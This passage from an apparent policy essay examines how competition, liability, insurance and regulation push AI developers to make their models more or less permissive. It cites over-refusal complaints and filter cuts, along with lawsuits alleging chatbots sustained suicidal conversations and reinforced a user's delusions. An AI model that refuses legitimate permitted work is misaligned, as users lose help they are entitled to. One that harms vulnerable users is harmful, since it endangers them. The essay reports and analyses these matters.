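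Campbell therefore recommends that the surrounding system signal authorisation to the model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for approved defenders works similarly. But checking identities costs money and slows sales, while loosening the model for everyone is cheap. Security professionals put particularly strong pressure on developers because they have budgets and can argue convincingly that refusing them endangers the public. A developer that cannot verify them may give in and end up answering attackers too.

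In September 2026, Anthropic responded to similar complaints that the first release of its Fable model refused legitimate requests too readily. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic announced that its updated models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often per session in cybersecurity work for some users. These interventions send a request to a more restricted response, so Anthropic changed a system-level safeguard and may not have changed the model's training.

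This is some of the clearest evidence that competition reduces over-refusal. Anthropic wanted to win back users it had annoyed even though it was growing very fast. But we can't tell from its percentages whether its filters became more accurate or merely looser.

### How liability makes outsiders' losses a cost to the seller

In the inequality *r* > *s* × *h*, liability works by raising *s*, the share of the harm that comes back to the developer. For damages awarded by a court, this share is roughly

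*s* = *t* × *w* × *d*

where *t* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the model, *w* is the chance that a court then holds the developer responsible, and *d* is the share of the harm that the damages cover. If *t* is 10%, *w* is 30% and the damages cover everything, *s* is only 3%. A kind of request that does $1 million of harm would then cost the developer an expected $30,000, and the developer would profit by complying whenever refusal would lose it more than that.

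Courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages. In the example, they would have to award about 33 times the harm for the developer to bear all of it on average. American courts can award punitive damages, but the Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Liability therefore works best for harms that victims can easily trace and poorly for scattered ones such as email fraud.

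It also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, Nolan reports. A pandemic started with a model's help could do far more damage than that.

A valuable company has a lot to lose from a disaster even if nobody sues. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Suppose looser safety training would add $2.5 billion a year to its revenue but also add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that halves its value. That added risk costs shareholders an expected $3 billion a year, so the change loses them money even if the extra revenue is all profit. For a start-up worth $1 billion, the same risk costs $1.5 million a year, so a much smaller increase in revenue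 would justify it. The incentive to be careful grows with the company's value, as in economic models where a well-known seller has more reputation to lose than a newcomer.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its own caution is not enough, because a serious incident involving any leading developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Boston 25 News quotes the passage in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk before selling shares, so the passage is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic considers such an incident, but it does describe the shared hazard in Gan's model of a race.

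Shareholders may also push against restraint. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warns that if OpenAI released a more powerful product, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe. Dario Amodei promised at the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. That promise was easy to make on a day when investors were eager to buy. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

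### Lawsuits over self-harm

Families of people who killed themselves have brought the best-known cases against chatbot companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

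The settlement leaves the main legal questions open, but lawsuits and attention from regulators had already changed the product. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up the business of enthusiastic customers.

*Raine v. OpenAI* bears more directly on competition. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, killed himself. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before his death. According to the complaint, OpenAI at first instructed the model to refuse to discuss the subject, but later instructed it to keep the conversation going. The Raines argue that OpenAI wanted to keep people using the product.

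OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, arguing that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. There is also a possible clinical reason for the change in the guidelines, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. The company's internal records from that period could show why it made the change. A trial could make those records public, but a settlement probably would not.

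Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. All of these cases concern harm to the user. The following month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Adams was neither a buyer nor a seller, so a victory for her estate would extend liability to harm suffered by third parties, which is the main concern of the argument about competition.

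In another suit, Moran reports, a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. American courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which will be difficult because the harm has not happened yet. The self-harm suits have an identifiable victim and a saved conversation, so *t* is close to 1. Few victims of a cyberattack or fraud could produce a similar record.

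### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance could weaken or strengthen the effect of liability, depending on its terms. A company that pays a fixed premium for full cover no longer pays for each additional harm. If the insurer charges less for a safer model, or refuses to cover an untested one, the company has a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI models, since those businesses hold the ordinary liability policies.

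An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that caused it. A retailer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine would have to pay the customer itself, so it may want a model that refuses more often. It could then push the developer in the opposite direction from an Arena voter. But the exclusion gives the retailer no reason to care what the model would do for other people if the retailer would not have to pay for the harm.

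Some newer insurers set conditions for cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links cover for AI agents to a standard that requires independent testing, including attempts to make the agent produce harmful output. Insurers have long played a similar role in fire safety by charging more to insure buildings without sprinklers. However, the start-up's scheme covers business products with fairly ordinary risks.

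In its prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for such an incident. Developers may therefore want to form a mutual insurer and police one another, as one expert hoped, but their combined funds could still be too small to cover the losses.

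### Rules about answers and rules about process

Regulators can tell a developer what its model must not do, or they can require it to assess risks, write a policy and report incidents. Only the first kind of rule directly limits how permissive a developer can make its model to win customers.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it govern the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Indirectly |
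| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | AI systems must not be used to make them | Yes |
| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243), since January 2026 | Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages self-harm, and must protect minors | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
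| White House accord, September 2026 | Signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers in the table over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine them up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, which would put the 2027 limit at around $1 billion or more.

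The Act doesn't list requests that a model must refuse. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists training a model to refuse as one possible measure, alongside filters and restricted access. A developer could therefore weaken its model's training and still satisfy the Commission with a good filter. The filter may protect the public equally well if the model runs only on the developer's computers, but not if the model is open-weight, because users can leave the filter out.

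The ban on intimate images is much more specific. It covers the harm that Grok's edited pictures made notorious, and it binds every company selling in Europe, just as the joint rule binds both companies in the two-seller example. Such a rule is practical when legislators can describe the forbidden result precisely. That would be much harder in dual-use biology, where the same answer could help a vaccine laboratory or someone making a weapon.

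New York's legislature tried a broader prohibition in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final law relies mainly on disclosure. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, an amount Anthropic earns in about 20 minutes at its October run rate.

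A disclosure law can affect a model's behaviour, because a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the developer writes the framework. If the framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none, the developer can weaken its model's safeguards in that situation without breaking the law.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The president and the companies' customers had reason to want reassurance after the summer's break-ins. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a joint promise, and outside auditors could in principle tell each signatory whether the others were keeping it. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and it doesn't specify which requests a model should refuse. It also leaves out Mistral and DeepSeek, whose models refused almost none of the openly harmful requests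 in *RefusalBench*.

### Governments that want fewer refusals

The American government has also pressed developers to loosen their models. Under a July 2025 policy, the Trump administration buys only "ideologically neutral" models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require models to alter "truthful outputs". A state law that requires a model to refuse a request could be challenged on that ground if the withheld answer is accurate, as instructions for making a weapon might be.

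The Pentagon put more direct pressure on Anthropic in their dispute over military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. It also announced that it would no longer depend on a single supplier, which gives it an alternative whenever one model refuses.

In the same month, however, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its newest models. The company was under pressure from one part of the government for restricting its model too much and from another for making it too widely available. Despite both disputes, its run-rate revenue rose by more than $30 billion between May and the end of October.
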